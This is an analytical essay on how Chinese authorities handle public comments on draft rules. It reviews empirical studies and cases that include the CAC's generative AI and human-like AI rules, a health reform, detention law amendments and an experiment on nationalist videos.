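The largest body of evidence on comments and replies comes from Balla, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Notice the Comment?*. In 2020 they audited 58 government websites, 26 belonging to central ministries and 32 to provinces and other subnational governments. They found 16 organisations that published both the comments on their drafts, in full or in summary, and their replies. Only two of these, the Ministry of Transport and the central bank, were central government bodies.

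The audit did not include the CAC. It did include the industry ministry, the police ministry and the state planning commission, which later co-signed the rule on human-like AI, but none of them was among the 16. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about the people who write China's AI rules. Balla and colleagues suggest treating their results as an upper limit, because the results come from the most forthcoming organisations in the country.

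The 16 organisations had posted 1,233 consultations held between 2004 and 2020. They replied publicly in 599 of them, or 49%. In the rest, they did not disclose even whether they had received any comments. The replies could be perfunctory. The Ministry of Transport announced that it had received 221 comments on the safety of river traffic and that it planned to adopt 53 and reject 167, which leaves one unaccounted for. A typical reply appeared about seven weeks after comments closed, though one took 466 days and a few appeared before the comment period ended.

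The researchers could find the number of comments for 591 of the consultations. More than half of these drew seven or fewer comments, and 96 drew none. A few very large consultations, including one with 4,310 comments, raised the average to 65. A ministry cannot learn what the country thinks from seven comments, but it might still learn that a clause is unworkable, since one competent person can point that out.

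Organisations were more likely to reply publicly when more people had commented, with each extra comment associated with about 4.5% higher odds of a reply. This result is only borderline significant, and it is also weakened by missing data, since organisations that did not reply publicly generally did not disclose how many comments they had received. More comments did not bring longer or more favourable replies.

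The two central ministries took about 42 days longer to reply than the subnational governments, wrote replies that were 626 characters shorter, and agreed with commenters less often. Balla and colleagues think provinces and cities may need the information more, since Beijing has them make a lot of policy without giving them enough money to do it. But the comparison includes only two central bodies, a transport ministry and the central bank, and either may usually write short replies.

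Seven of the subnational governments published full comments with individual replies, which gave the researchers 653 pairs to study. Comments averaged 94 Chinese characters and replies 55. Of the replies that took a position, 40% agreed with the commenter, 49% disagreed and the rest did both. In an exchange about education reform in Jiangsu, a commenter wanted the province to advance its examination system "steadily", and the education bureau agreed to advance it "actively and prudently".

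All 653 comments received a reply, but longer and more negative comments got fuller ones. Each extra 100 characters in a comment was associated with about 12 more characters in the reply, and longer comments were also more likely to get reasons. Critics typically got a refusal with reasons, while supporters typically got a short note of agreement. Replies to negative comments were on average 30 characters longer than replies to positive ones, far more likely to give reasons, and less likely to agree.

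This could mean that officials take critics seriously, or that rejecting a comment takes more words than agreeing with it. The analysis doesn't separate the two explanations because its estimates of how long or how reasoned a reply was don't adjust for whether officials agreed with the comment.

The number of critical comments is also small. The researchers could classify the tone of only 560 comments, because the other 93 did not directly address the draft. Of the 560, 87% were neutral, 9% positive and 4% negative, so a general claim about how Chinese governments treat criticism rests on about 22 comments. Tone was also the one measure on which the people classifying the data agreed only moderately, and reclassifying five or six of the negative comments would reduce their number by about a quarter.

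The statistical model makes this worse because it scores comments as −1 (negative), 0 (neutral) or +1 (positive) and assumes that each step has the same effect. There were about 50 positive comments, more than twice as many as negative ones. The estimated effect of "negativity" may therefore largely reflect officials' brief thanks to supporters. The finding on length is much firmer because it uses all the comments.

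Other results in Balla and colleagues fit poorly with the idea that officials are looking for information. Only 8% of comments mentioned professional expertise or personal experience, and those comments were treated no better than the rest. Another 40% or so recommended changes to specific provisions, which a drafter short of information should want most, but they got shorter replies and more disagreement. But a reply is an imperfect sign of what an official has learned. He may take a comment's point to his superior and still send back a form response.

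### Far more comments in Hong Kong

Hong Kong has no fully elected government either, but its consultations have drawn far more comments than those in Guangzhou, a much larger city nearby. *Transparency, participation, and responsiveness in Hong Kong consultative policymaking* (Balla, Chen and Yeung, 2025) covers 517 Hong Kong consultations held between 1997 and 2021. Those with an available comment count drew an average of 3,648 comments, and one drew 139,000. The average in Guangzhou was 114.

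A few very large consultations pull up the Hong Kong average, but they don't explain the whole gap, because more than a fifth of the proposals drew over 1,000 comments. Hong Kong also makes commenting easier. People had 73 days on average, against 22 in the mainland study, and officials held public forums in nearly three quarters of the consultations with records on this point. Hong Kong has also long had an active civil society. Low participation is therefore not inevitable under an unelected government. Short deadlines and obstacles to organising probably explain some of it on the mainland.

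Hong Kong's government was much worse at answering comments. Balla and colleagues could find documents reporting the results for only 58% of consultations, and just three of these documents replied to individual comments. Even so, they found no decline over time in participation, transparency or replies, although they had expected the procedure to decay as Beijing tightened its control over the city.

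The data behind that finding end in 2021, the year after Beijing imposed a national security law on the city, so they cover little of the period when one would most expect a change. The researchers also measured the procedure and did not analyse what people wrote, so the number of comments would look the same even if residents had started leaving out their real objections.

### What spoils the information

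Only 4% of the comments published on the mainland were negative. Fear may be the reason, but the figure doesn't prove it, because the governments chose which comments to post and may have left out the rude ones. Earlier research cited by Balla and colleagues found that negative comments were common. The way comments are published may still discourage criticism. The seven governments published the commenter's name with 29% of the comments, so someone who criticises a draft can't count on staying anonymous.

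People who expose local officials run a more serious risk. China Media Project reports that police from Chengdu detained the investigative journalist Liu Hu and his colleague Wu Yingjiao over an article alleging that officials in Sichuan had broken an agreement with investors in a construction project and seized control of the assets. The police announced charges of false accusation and illegal business operations. In Lorentzen's account, the central government wants this kind of reporting because it concerns low-level officials rather than senior ones. But local officials have police forces and can use them to frighten witnesses, so Beijing may never hear about corruption in Sichuan even if it is willing to.

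People who complain are not representative of everyone who is discontented. Tsai and Xu (2017), in *Outspoken Insiders*, found that Chinese citizens with political connections complain more about public services than other people do, although they are no more dissatisfied. Connected citizens presumably know whom to call and worry less about the consequences. A government that relies on complaints to locate discontent will therefore favour the connected when it improves services.

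The Wilson Center's *Evaluating the Impact of Xi’s “Responsive Government” Reforms on Policy Deliberation* describes the government's shift under Xi from community-based channels to collecting information from "atomized citizens". This makes sense in terms of the models, since people who complain one at a time don't find out how many others agree with them. But a residents' group that argues over a problem before writing can weed out mistakes and work out what most of its members want, whereas officials who receive 300 separate messages have to do that work themselves.

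With AI, the public's limited technical knowledge is a further problem. Hong Yanqing's proposed test for emotional interaction depends partly on whether a system has emotion recognition switched on, and few parents can find that out. Most people who can find out work for or advise the companies that the rule would bind, so they have an interest in where the regulator sets the boundary. The only consultation in the Hong Kong study known to have drawn no comments was about radar for cars. Ordinary people plausibly had nothing to say about it, though a single case is weak evidence.

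Ordinary users know things that companies may not volunteer. A developer can tell the CAC how often its app displays the reminder to pause, but a mother with no engineering training can report that her son has learned to dismiss it without reading it. Consultations on AI rules are probably best at collecting this sort of fact about how a product affects its users. They are much worse at getting independent advice on how the product works.

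Even a true and useful complaint can inform senior officials only if it reaches them. Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, used internal communications between a Chinese agency that monitored online complaints and the higher officials it reported to, comparing what citizens had posted publicly with what the agency passed on. The agency systematically withheld complaints of corruption that implicated lower-level officials or people tied to them by patronage. It mainly omitted the wrongdoing and seldom falsified anything. Although the posts were public, the higher officials didn't learn of them through the agency's reports.

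Pressure from superiors doesn't reliably make local officials address complaints. Hu, Gong and Zhao (2025), in *Mechanical Responsiveness*, studied China's online petition system through quantitative analysis and interviews held between 2022 and 2024. According to HKU Law's summary (2025), local officials under intense pressure from their superiors often deal with complaints for show, and citizens may lose faith in the system and withdraw from politics. The government then loses information, because superiors see these complaints marked as resolved and people who think nobody will read their complaints stop writing. By contrast, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *How institutionalized feedback works* that authoritarian governments take complaints seriously and do not respond only to threats of instability.

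Comments on a CAC draft pass through fewer officials than a petition from a county town, because they go straight to the Beijing bureau in charge of the draft. But that bureau then has to summarise the criticism of its own work for the legal office, which gives it some reason to leave things out. Because the comments stay private, researchers cannot repeat Pan and Chen's comparison to check whether it does.

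Officials' incentive to hide complaints also depends on whose AI the complaints concern. An official who reads a complaint about a companion app has usually done nothing wrong, so he can pass it on without risk to himself and perhaps get some credit for vigilance. But the police may well be the first to read a resident's complaint about their facial recognition cameras. Beijing is therefore probably better informed about how companies use AI than about how its own local governments do. A city that has invested in an AI firm would be an exception, because it would have reason to hide complaints about the firm as well as complaints about its own use of AI.

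## Responsiveness: whether comments change the rules

A comment changes a rule only if officials revise the rule because of it. They can also learn from a comment and leave the rule as it was, or do what a commenter wanted without having read her comment. Suppose the mother whose son clicks away the two-hour reminder asks the CAC for a warning he can't dismiss. An official might write back to thank her. The CAC might drop the reminder from the final rule because the industry ministry thinks nobody can enforce it. Or the CAC might redesign the reminder because she and other parents have shown that it doesn't work. People who write about Chinese consultation call all three "responsiveness", but only in the third case have comments changed the rule.

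Balla and colleagues call it procedural responsiveness when officials answer comments, and substantive responsiveness when the answers have some content, such as agreement or reasons. This is a broad use of "substantive", since a ministry could agree with every commenter and then issue its draft unchanged. They warn that the replies they studied may be "merely window dressing". Commenters presumably care whether officials accept their requests and change the policy, which is a stricter standard.

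To show that comments changed a rule, a researcher needs to know what people asked for, how the text changed, and what officials would have done without the comments. Outsiders can compare the CAC's drafts with its final rules, but they can't read the comments, so the best evidence on causation comes from a different agency and a different subject.

### The health reform of 2008

In 2008 the state planning commission put a blueprint for health-care reform on its website. The government collected 27,899 comments and then published a revised draft. Kornreich (2019), in *Authoritarian responsiveness*, coded a random 2% of the comments, about 558, and tested whether they helped explain the revisions.

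Kornreich controlled for media content and for the preferences of the bureaucracy because officials may already have meant to grant a popular demand. If newspapers had spent months on the price of medicines, people would have written in about it, and the planners might have been reacting to the newspapers rather than to the comments. If the health ministry wanted more money for hospitals, hospital staff who commented probably wanted it too.

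Still, the more comments called for a change to a provision, the more likely the government was to make it, according to Balla and colleagues' summary of the result. Officials also responded more to "street-level implementers", the people who would have to carry out the reform, than to other social groups. In his dissertation, *The politics of consultative authoritarianism*, Kornreich suggests that officials were trying to make sure the policy would run smoothly. On that account, a nurse's comment that a clause can't work on her ward is more useful to officials than a patient's comment that it is unfair.

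A student-written case study on Participedia, which gives a higher total of 35,260 comments, identifies two points in the final plan that matched complaints: the cost of care and the difficulty of claiming on insurance after moving to another part of the country. The insurance problem is specific enough that planners in Beijing might have learned of it from the comments, but they would hardly have needed comments to know that health care was expensive.

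A sample of 558 is large enough to measure popular demands. If 5% of all commenters wanted the same change, the estimate would fall between 3% and 7%. The sample is much worse at measuring rare demands. A demand made by 50 people would appear in it once on average, and more than a third of the time would not appear at all. Kornreich's method can therefore detect what happens when many people want the same thing, but it would probably miss a hospital accountant who notices that two clauses contradict each other. Most Chinese consultations draw only a handful of comments, so isolated comments like the accountant's are more common than mass demands.

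Officials may also have been unusually willing to listen. Kornreich's dissertation argues that consultation with experts widens when ministries are fighting, because the ministry that thinks it is losing brings in more people. Brussee counts the health reform among the cases in which consultation helped to break a deadlock between agencies. When the government is divided, a few thousand comments favoring one side could plausibly tip the decision, but they might have no effect where the leadership has already made up its mind.

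### Twenty-five drafts and their final texts

Researchers outside the CAC cannot repeat Kornreich's study for AI rules because they don't have the comments. Brussee instead measured how much the CAC's texts changed between draft and final version. He collected the rules and similar documents the CAC produced between 2014, when the State Council put it in charge of online content, and the end of 2023. He found 49 finished documents and 33 public drafts. Eight of the drafts had not yet become rules, which left 25 pairs to compare.

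He scored each pair on two standard measures. Jaccard similarity is the number of different words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Cosine similarity treats each text as a list of word counts, a and b, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Cosine and Jaccard similarity both run from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1. Cosine similarity depends on the proportions in which words occur, so text length has fairly little effect on it. Jaccard similarity changes more when drafters add or drop a concept.

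The table compares an invented draft clause, "Providers must warn users after two hours online," with two possible final versions. The draft clause has eight different words.

| Final version | Words shared | Words in either | Jaccard | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers must warn users after six hours online. | 7 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Companies have to alert customers once two hours pass. | 2 | 15 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

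Text-similarity scores can be a poor guide to how much a rule has changed. Changing "two" to "six" triples the time before anyone gets a warning but barely affects the score, while the reworded clause scores as practically a new rule even though its meaning is almost the same as the draft's. These errors partly even out over a long document, because drafters who want a different rule usually have to write different words. The scores also don't show whether the rewriting favoured parents, companies or the police.

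Brussee expected the CAC to change less where it already knew what it wanted. He assumed that it had strong preferences on censorship, critical infrastructure and its own procedures, moderate ones on AI and data exports, and weak ones on consumer protection, which mostly concerns personal data and children. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.78 for documents in the strong group and 0.53 for those in the weak group, so the CAC rewrote most where it probably cared least. (One heading in the paper states this result backwards, but the figures and the discussion agree with each other.)

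This finding is narrower than it seems because consumer protection is the only subject in the weak group. The 0.53 is therefore the typical score for the CAC's consumer rules, and anything else peculiar to those rules could have produced the gap. Brussee also had to infer the CAC's preferences from the subject of each document, since the CAC doesn't state how strong they are.

He found that whether a subject was contentious had no general effect on how much drafts changed. He assumed that consumer protection, AI and online content were contentious. But that group includes both the rules that changed most and some of those that changed least, so it is not surprising that its average was close to that of the other documents. The differences within the group bear directly on the claim about AI consultations. Drafts changed a good deal where people's quarrel was with companies, as it is over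 personal data, but little where it was with the state, as it is over deleted posts and real-name registration.

The data fit two explanations equally well. The CAC may listen to complaints about firms and ignore complaints about the government. Or it may ignore objections to censorship because censorship is its core business, on which it has firm views. Anyone who objects to censorship is also criticising the state, so twenty-five documents can't show whether the target of the criticism or the firmness of the CAC's views explains the pattern.

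Brussee classed eight of the documents as breaking new ground, including the rules on blockchain, recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. These also changed about as much as the rest.

The number of agencies that signed the final rule mattered more. Similarity fell as signatories increased, with a correlation of −0.25 on the Jaccard measure and −0.38 on the cosine. The Cybersecurity Review Measures of 2022 were an exception, with 13 co-issuing agencies and hardly any changes, and the correlation is much stronger without them. Brussee has a decent reason for treating them as special, since they are closely tied to national security, but with so few documents it is risky to drop the one that doesn't fit. With all 25 included, a correlation would need a magnitude of about 0.40 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and neither figure reaches that.

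The direction of causation is also unclear. More ministries may demand more changes, or the CAC may bring in other ministries to help rescue a draft that is already in trouble. The finding does cast doubt on the older view that the CAC simply overrides other agencies. Earlier researchers had concluded from the Cybersecurity Law that other regulators could barely influence a CAC text, and that little could change once a draft was public.

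Closed meetings that may overlap with a comment period are one obstacle to showing that comments changed a rule. Another, which more documents would not remove, is that agencies publish no draft when they skip consultation, so nobody can measure how much those rules changed through bargaining among ministries alone. Without that comparison, a low similarity score shows only that the text changed after a comment period.

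Ignoring comments can cause problems for the CAC too. In 2022 it set up security assessments for companies that wanted to send data abroad, although businesses had voiced concerns about the scheme. The local offices carrying out the assessments could barely function, and they approved only a handful of applications in the first year or two. In 2024 the CAC reversed many of the restrictions. Brussee suggests that the CAC would have benefited from taking the complaints more seriously, however firm its views on security.

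### The generative AI rules of 2023

The CAC published its draft rule on generative AI in April 2023, 132 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. No earlier CAC policy document had used the term "generative AI". According to Brussee, the draft largely kept the CAC's existing approach to policing online content, which made the company that runs a service responsible for everything the service produces. He borrows an example from Jeremy Daum, who translates Chinese law, to show why this was nearly unworkable. A drawing of a dragon is fake because dragons don't exist, but it is also a faithful picture of a creature from folklore. Whether it misleads anyone depends on what the user does with it, and the company can't know that in advance.

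Few people expected the CAC to retreat. None of the ten experts who discussed the draft in a DigiChina forum explicitly raised the possibility of a major overhaul. Experts in China published critical articles, which they also sent to the CAC, and recommended a softer approach that would protect the technology's development. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng list Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, three other companies, and research institutes affiliated with bodies such as the industry ministry among those whose feedback appears to have influenced the rules.

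The CAC and six other bodies published the final text in July, 64 days after comments closed. By Brussee's measures, it is the CAC's second most heavily amended document. The table lists the main changes, mostly as Sun and Zeng describe them.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Unclear whether the rule applies | Exempt if the public gets no service |
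| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Illegal output | Companies must prevent a repeat within three months | Companies must stop it, remove it and report it |
| Profiling users from what they type | Forbidden | No ban |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or refusal to cooperate | None in the measures, though regulators can suspend a service |
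| Duties of users | None | Users must also avoid prohibited content |

On scope, the CAC gave up less than some accounts suggest. Brussee writes that the draft covered all deployments of generative AI and the final rule only those that face the public. But the comparison of the two texts by Han Kun Law Offices shows that the draft already dealt with developing or using products to serve "the public" in China. What it left open was whether a company came under the rule while it was still building a model, or when it licensed one for its own staff. The final text resolved these doubts in the companies' favour, which was worth a great deal to them. (The exemption also names some public institutions, which matters for the state's own use of AI.)

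The final rule also softened companies' liability for output but did not remove it. Brussee reads it as requiring only "sufficient measures" against unwanted content. Sun and Zeng stress that companies still bear responsibility as "producers of online information content", a category that the CAC had defined in 2019. TC260, the CAC's standards committee, then drafted detailed requirements for how companies must train and test their models. The CAC could check whether companies met these requirements, while the standard it gave up had been impossible to meet.

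Companies and laboratories clearly gained, and so did several ministries. The final text added articles on promoting AI, and Sun and Zeng expect the ministries for science and industry and the state planning commission, rather than the CAC, to oversee that work. Gains for ordinary users are harder to find. The final text imposed duties on them that the draft had not, and it dropped the ban on profiling. The drafters may have thought the ban redundant, since China also has a general law on personal information. But few members of the public are likely to have asked for its removal, which suggests that users' comments did not drive the revision.

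It is much harder to establish whether public comments or private lobbying caused the retreat. Some people involved credit the comments. Lawyers at Han Kun Law Offices wrote that the CAC had "absorbed" public opinion when it exempted research and internal use. Experts had also published critical articles calling for roughly the changes the CAC later made. Sun and Zeng say more cautiously that the changes "appear attributable" to feedback from industry and legal experts, some of it in public statements.

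But a company like Baidu does not depend on the public e-mail address. It could have made the same arguments to the CAC in closed meetings or through the industry ministry, which signed the final text. In a 2024 chapter for the Wilson Center, the political scientist Jessica Teets ranks public comments as less effective than closed consultations. She also finds that Xi's government has expanded the comment process while increasingly getting its information from more exclusive channels.

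According to Sun and Zeng, the CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, only 13 days after comments closed. Officials could have read many comments in that time, but they would have had very little time to rethink the rule and get six other bodies to agree. The CAC had therefore probably begun its revision while comments were still coming in, and perhaps earlier.

Some of the changes almost certainly had nothing to do with comments. The final text extends to foreign services that people in China can reach, and allows the CAC to have them blocked. Sun and Zeng connect this to users who were getting around the restrictions, for example by buying ChatGPT logins on the shopping site Taobao. Commenters are unlikely to have requested this change. The revision mixes concessions to business with new powers for the regulator, as one would expect if several parties inside the government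 had each wanted something.

Comments and lobbying may also have worked together. An official at the industry ministry who already thought the draft too strict could point to the many published criticisms from respected lawyers and engineers. Companies could argue that falling behind the United States was itself a threat to national security, an argument the CAC can't easily dismiss. In that case the comments mattered because someone inside the government found them useful. Brussee similarly thinks that the CAC accepts outside input when it serves the CAC's own agenda. The summary at the head of his article makes a stronger claim, that consultation "led to" the U-turn.

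### Human-like AI, from draft to final rule

The rules on human-like AI services are a new case, issued after Brussee's data end. The clearest change between draft and final text is in Article 2, which defines what the rules cover. The draft, as quoted by Han Kun Law Offices, applied to services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication and engage in "emotional interaction" with people. In the final text, as translated by City-Yuwa, the interaction must be "sustained". Conventus Law, a legal news site, adds that the final measures expressly exclude customer service, question answering, work assistance and educational tools, provided that these don't offer sustained emotional interaction. The draft already covered only services offered to the public, as Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* points out, so this time companies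 got relief through a narrower definition of the product.

In early January 2026, while comments were open, Han Kun's lawyers remarked that the term "emotional interaction" was vague. They or their clients may have told the CAC so. But the problem was obvious enough that any ministry thinking of putting a chatbot on its own help line would have noticed it unprompted. The CAC also didn't fully solve it. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) write in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the final definitions still need work, and recommend a general description followed by a list of examples.

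The final text kept the two-hour reminder. If any parent told the CAC that teenagers click the reminder away, the comment did not change the threshold.

The CAC also kept the user thresholds at which a service needs a security assessment. Mayer Brown (2026) lists the triggers in the draft: launching the service, making major technical changes to it, reaching a million registered or 100,000 monthly users, or posing a possible risk to national security or the public interest. Conventus Law gives the same user numbers for the final rule, but says that only large providers must file an assessment before launch. That would be a real concession to start-ups, but the summary has probably merged separate triggers, since a service can hardly have a million users before it launches. It would be unwise to count this as a change.

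The opening article gives another reason to interpret word counts with care. The draft version named eight laws and regulations as the legal basis, and the final version names four. Brussee's measures would count that as a fair amount of rewriting, even though it makes no difference to anyone who uses or sells a companion app.

On these points, the human-like AI rules resemble the generative AI rules. The CAC narrowed their scope to exclude ordinary business software, but left the duties of the companies still covered largely unchanged. With the generative AI rules, it had also softened those duties. One possible reason for the difference is that companion apps have less support in government than large language models, since it is hard to argue that China will fall behind the United States without them.

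### A consultation on a police power

These rules mainly bind companies or professions. In 2011, however, the Chinese government asked for comments on a police power and afterwards made some concessions.

That August the National People's Congress posted draft amendments to the Criminal Procedure Law on its website and allowed a month for comments. The draft included "residential surveillance" at a designated location, in which police hold a suspect outside the normal detention system. Police had often used hotels or suburban apartments for this, according to the BBC's *China unveils new legislation on police detention power*, and former detainees had reported torture. The draft would let investigators hold people this way for up to six months in cases of state security, terrorism or major bribery. They would not have to tell the family if doing so might interfere with the investigation.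 Ai Weiwei had disappeared into this kind of detention for several months earlier that year.

The legislature received about 80,000 comments but didn't publish them, although the government had published those on the health reform, so some people posted their comments on microblogs. The Kyiv Post's *China to restrict secret detentions on paper* reports that Hu Jia, an activist who was himself under a form of house arrest, called the provision the "KGB clause". In November a United Nations working group warned that the amendments would legalise enforced disappearance.

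China partly dropped its plan to legalise secret detention in 2012, after a public consultation. The political scientist Steven Balla gave the consultation much of the credit in *Public Consultation and Legalized Detention in China* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), but he wrote two days before the vote and described the plan as scrapped. *China's New Criminal Procedure Law*, a comparison by the human rights group Dui Hua, shows that the amendments passed on 14 March removed the exception for sensitive cases, so police had to notify the family of anyone they held under residential surveillance at a designated location. But the legislators also removed the duty to tell the family why the police were holding him and where. The police could still keep a suspect in an undisclosed place for six months and prevent him from seeing his lawyer.

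The 1996 law had not required police to notify anyone about residential surveillance, so on paper the new law left families better off than either the old law or the draft. But it also gave police clear legal authority for something they had previously done without it, as critics pointed out at the time, according to Caixin's *China's New Detention Rules Put Enforcers to the Test* (2025).

The human rights researcher Joshua Rosenzweig told reporters that public feedback had been very important to the final clause. That is plausible, since the duty to notify families was what people had been demanding. But Chinese lawyers, the United Nations and witnesses before the US Congress also attacked the clause in the seven months between draft and vote, and the record does not show how much influence they had compared with the 80,000 comments.

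The episode does refute the idea that the Chinese government invites comments only on rules for companies, or never yields to criticism of the state. It is weaker evidence about AI consultations today. The legislature ran it, not the CAC, and it took place before Xi came to power. The government also conceded a safeguard and kept the power itself, which is roughly what Brussee's results would lead one to expect on a subject that touches the security of the state. (His word counts would badly understate the concession, though. Learning within a day that the police have your husband, and that he isn't dead in a ditch, is worth more than the few words it takes to require it.)

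The later restrictions on this power came from the authorities that supervise or use it. Prosecutors adopted oversight rules in October 2015, apparently to curb abuse, according to Dui Hua. A task force of Beijing prosecutors still found severe lapses the next year. In June 2025 the national prosecution service and the police ministry issued a document that made approval harder to get. Caixin's *China Tightens Rules on Controversial Detention System* (2025) reported the change four months later, citing a source in the prosecution service who confirmed that the document existed.

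## Consultation as a way to contain dissent

The 80,000 comments on the 2011 detention bill may have helped families get notice from the police. Whether writing them also made people less likely to protest is a separate question, which bears on the second premise's claim that a government gains calm as well as information from the criticism it allows.

Containment means keeping criticism from growing into organised or visible opposition, whether or not anyone fixes the problem. Consultation could do this in at least five ways. One is letting people vent, which is what people usually mean when they compare consultation to a safety valve. The table applies each way to the mother who dislikes the CAC's rules on companion apps.

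| Mechanism | How it would work on her | What researchers should see if it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | She sends her e-mail, feels that she has done her part and drops the matter | Commenters go on to protest less than similar people who had no chance to comment |
| Privacy | She writes to the CAC and not on Weibo | Public criticism falls when officials open a comment period |
| Division | Officials deal with her alone and ignore her parents' group | Individuals get answers that groups don't |
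| Identification | Officials notice that forty letters mention her name | People who organise comments later get more police visits or lose their accounts |
| Isolation | She thinks that few parents agree with her, or that they would disapprove of her for complaining | People criticise more once they learn that others share or tolerate their view |

A government can't easily use all five at once. For example, telling the mother that her letter counted and that thousands of others wrote too should give her relief, but it would undermine any attempt to make her feel alone.

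### What gets county officials to answer

The best evidence that Chinese officials answer complaints to head off trouble comes from a field experiment. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) posted a request for help on the web forums of 2,103 county governments. The supposed writer said that he and his wife had lost their jobs, his mother was ill and he had to pay his son's school fees. His neighbourhood committee had told him that he didn't qualify for *dibao*, the minimum-income benefit, and he asked the county's leader to help him get it.

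The researchers randomly assigned each county one of four versions. The first contained only the request. In the second, the man added that people around him were in the same position and that they would work out what to do together if the county couldn't help. In the third, he said he would have to report the problem to higher officials. In the fourth, he described himself as a loyal, long-standing Party member.

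| Version | Counties that replied | Counties that replied in public | Public share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 32% | 21% | 66% |
| Hint of joint action | 42% | 32% | 76% |
| Threat to tell superiors | 40% | 26% | 64% |
| Party loyalty | 36% | 25% | 70% |

The hint of joint action raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points and the threat to tell superiors raised it by 8, but the difference between the two is well within the margin of error. The 4-point increase for Party loyalty could easily be due to chance. The hint was very mild, and most people who gave feedback on the design had expected it to be too weak to matter. The hint also brought more replies with useful details, such as the income limit for the benefit.

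This supports the idea that officials respond to prevent collective action, which is also what censors mainly try to prevent. But the public replies fit badly with the idea that officials keep complaints private and divide the people who make them. An official who wanted to split the man from his neighbours would presumably have written to him privately, but officials were more likely to answer publicly. Chen and colleagues suggest that, once several people share a grievance, a public answer takes less effort than finding each of them. The threat to tell superiors led to a smaller and less certain increase in public replies. Chen and colleagues think officials facing this threat would prefer to solve the problem without spreading the bad news.

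Officials could infer from the hint of joint action both that the man might organise and that other people had the same problem. An official who did not fear protest might still think a question from a whole neighbourhood more worth answering than one from a single household. A version that mentioned the neighbours but not joint action would have distinguished between these explanations.

The experiment also measured only what officials wrote, so it doesn't show whether a real applicant would have received any money. County officials have reason to fear both protests outside their offices and pressure from their superiors. The CAC bureau that reads comments on AI drafts is much less exposed to either. The experiment therefore shows that some Chinese officials use answers to contain dissent, but it is weak evidence that the CAC does.

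About 80% of the county forums in the experiment required a name and 60% a phone number, but only about 10% required an identity number. The national legislature's online comment form has a field for occupation, and NPC Observer (2025) noted that the form for a draft law on villagers' committees included "villager" among the choices. Officials could use such details to find organisers, or to learn whether villagers support the draft. The details do not show that officials pursue commenters, and the experiment did not track what happened to anyone who complained. It also did not test whether complaining brings relief, because its complainant was invented.

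### A hundred thousand comments on a police law

There is better evidence for isolation, from a September 2023 consultation on revising the Public Security Administration Punishments Law. Under this law, the police can punish minor offences without going to court, including by detaining people for up to 15 days, or 20 for several offences. The police ministry was the revision's main drafter, according to the legislative history in NPC Observer's *Public Security Administration Punishments Law of the People’s Republic of China*.

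Most of the dispute was about Article 34, which would have let the police punish people for wearing clothes or symbols in public, or spreading speech, that harmed the "spirit" or hurt the "feelings" of the Chinese nation. The usual penalty would have been five to ten days' detention or a fine of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan. Legal scholars objected that nobody could say what the nation's feelings were, so individual police officers would decide what broke the law.

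Some of those scholars, and some bloggers, published their objections and urged readers to comment. Within days, 39,000 people had commented, according to The Standard's *Public security law changes spark concern*. By the end of the month, about 100,000 people had sent more than 120,000 comments. By comparison, the median consultation on the legislature's website draws 322 people, according to *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (Fisman, Li and Miao, 2025).

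On 11 September the legislature's staff directed people to the official comment channel in a statement that Trivium China's *Strong feelings about hurt feelings* (2023) called rare. Zhang's *Chinese legislature vows to listen to public feedback on proposed ‘hurt feelings’* reported a spokesman's promise that legislators would receive a detailed account of the changes. One could read this as an attempt to move an argument off social media and into a private channel, since the website shows how many people have commented but not what they wrote.

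If that was the aim, it isn't clear that the statement worked. Critics had been using social media to send each other to the comment page, so public and private criticism were growing together. We would need a count of critical posts before and after the statement to know whether it reduced public criticism.

### What one-minute videos did to the comments

While the comment period was open, users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, saw many short videos supporting the new clause. Fisman and colleagues tested how such videos affected people's willingness to comment. They surveyed people across China through a commercial platform between 10 and 20 September and kept 2,122 valid responses.

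The researchers randomly assigned participants to watch a nationalist video that defended the clause, a critical video that attacked its vagueness, one of each, or nothing. Each kind of video came in a calm and an emotional version. All were real clips of about a minute that had circulated widely, and the researchers removed signs of who had published them. At the end, participants could send the government a real comment on the bill, which had not yet passed. The researchers submitted these comments anonymously to the legislature's website.

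In the control group, 11.4% of participants wrote a comment opposing the clause and 5.6% wrote one supporting it. Critical videos raised the share of participants writing opposing comments by 6.6 percentage points. Nationalist videos lowered that share by 4.8 points and raised the share writing supportive comments by 4.0 points. Adding these effects to the control group's rates gives the following numbers for every 1,000 participants.

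| Video | Opposing comments | Supportive comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 114 | 56 |
| Critical | 180 | 56 (no detectable change) |
| Nationalist, both versions | 66 | 96 |
| Nationalist, emotional version only | 43 | 137 |

Critics outnumbered supporters by two to one among participants who saw no video, but supporters outnumbered critics by three to one among those who saw a single emotional nationalist video. An official counting comments to gauge public opinion would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two groups. Participants who saw both a nationalist and a critical video commented much as the control group did, so the two videos seem to have cancelled each other out. Of the critical videos, only the calm one had much effect, which surprised the researchers.

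These are large effects for one minute of video, but the setting made commenting unusually easy. The researchers sent the comments for participants. Before writing, everyone had also read three passages meant to show why commenting mattered: how many opinions people had sent in on earlier bills, cases in which innocent people had suffered from abuse of power, and a women's rights bill that legislators had changed after public feedback. The 11.4% therefore doesn't show how many ordinary people would comment unprompted. The passages don't explain the differences between the groups, because everyone read them. Participants' stated willingness to give an opinion also followed a similar pattern when the researchers asked immediately after the video.

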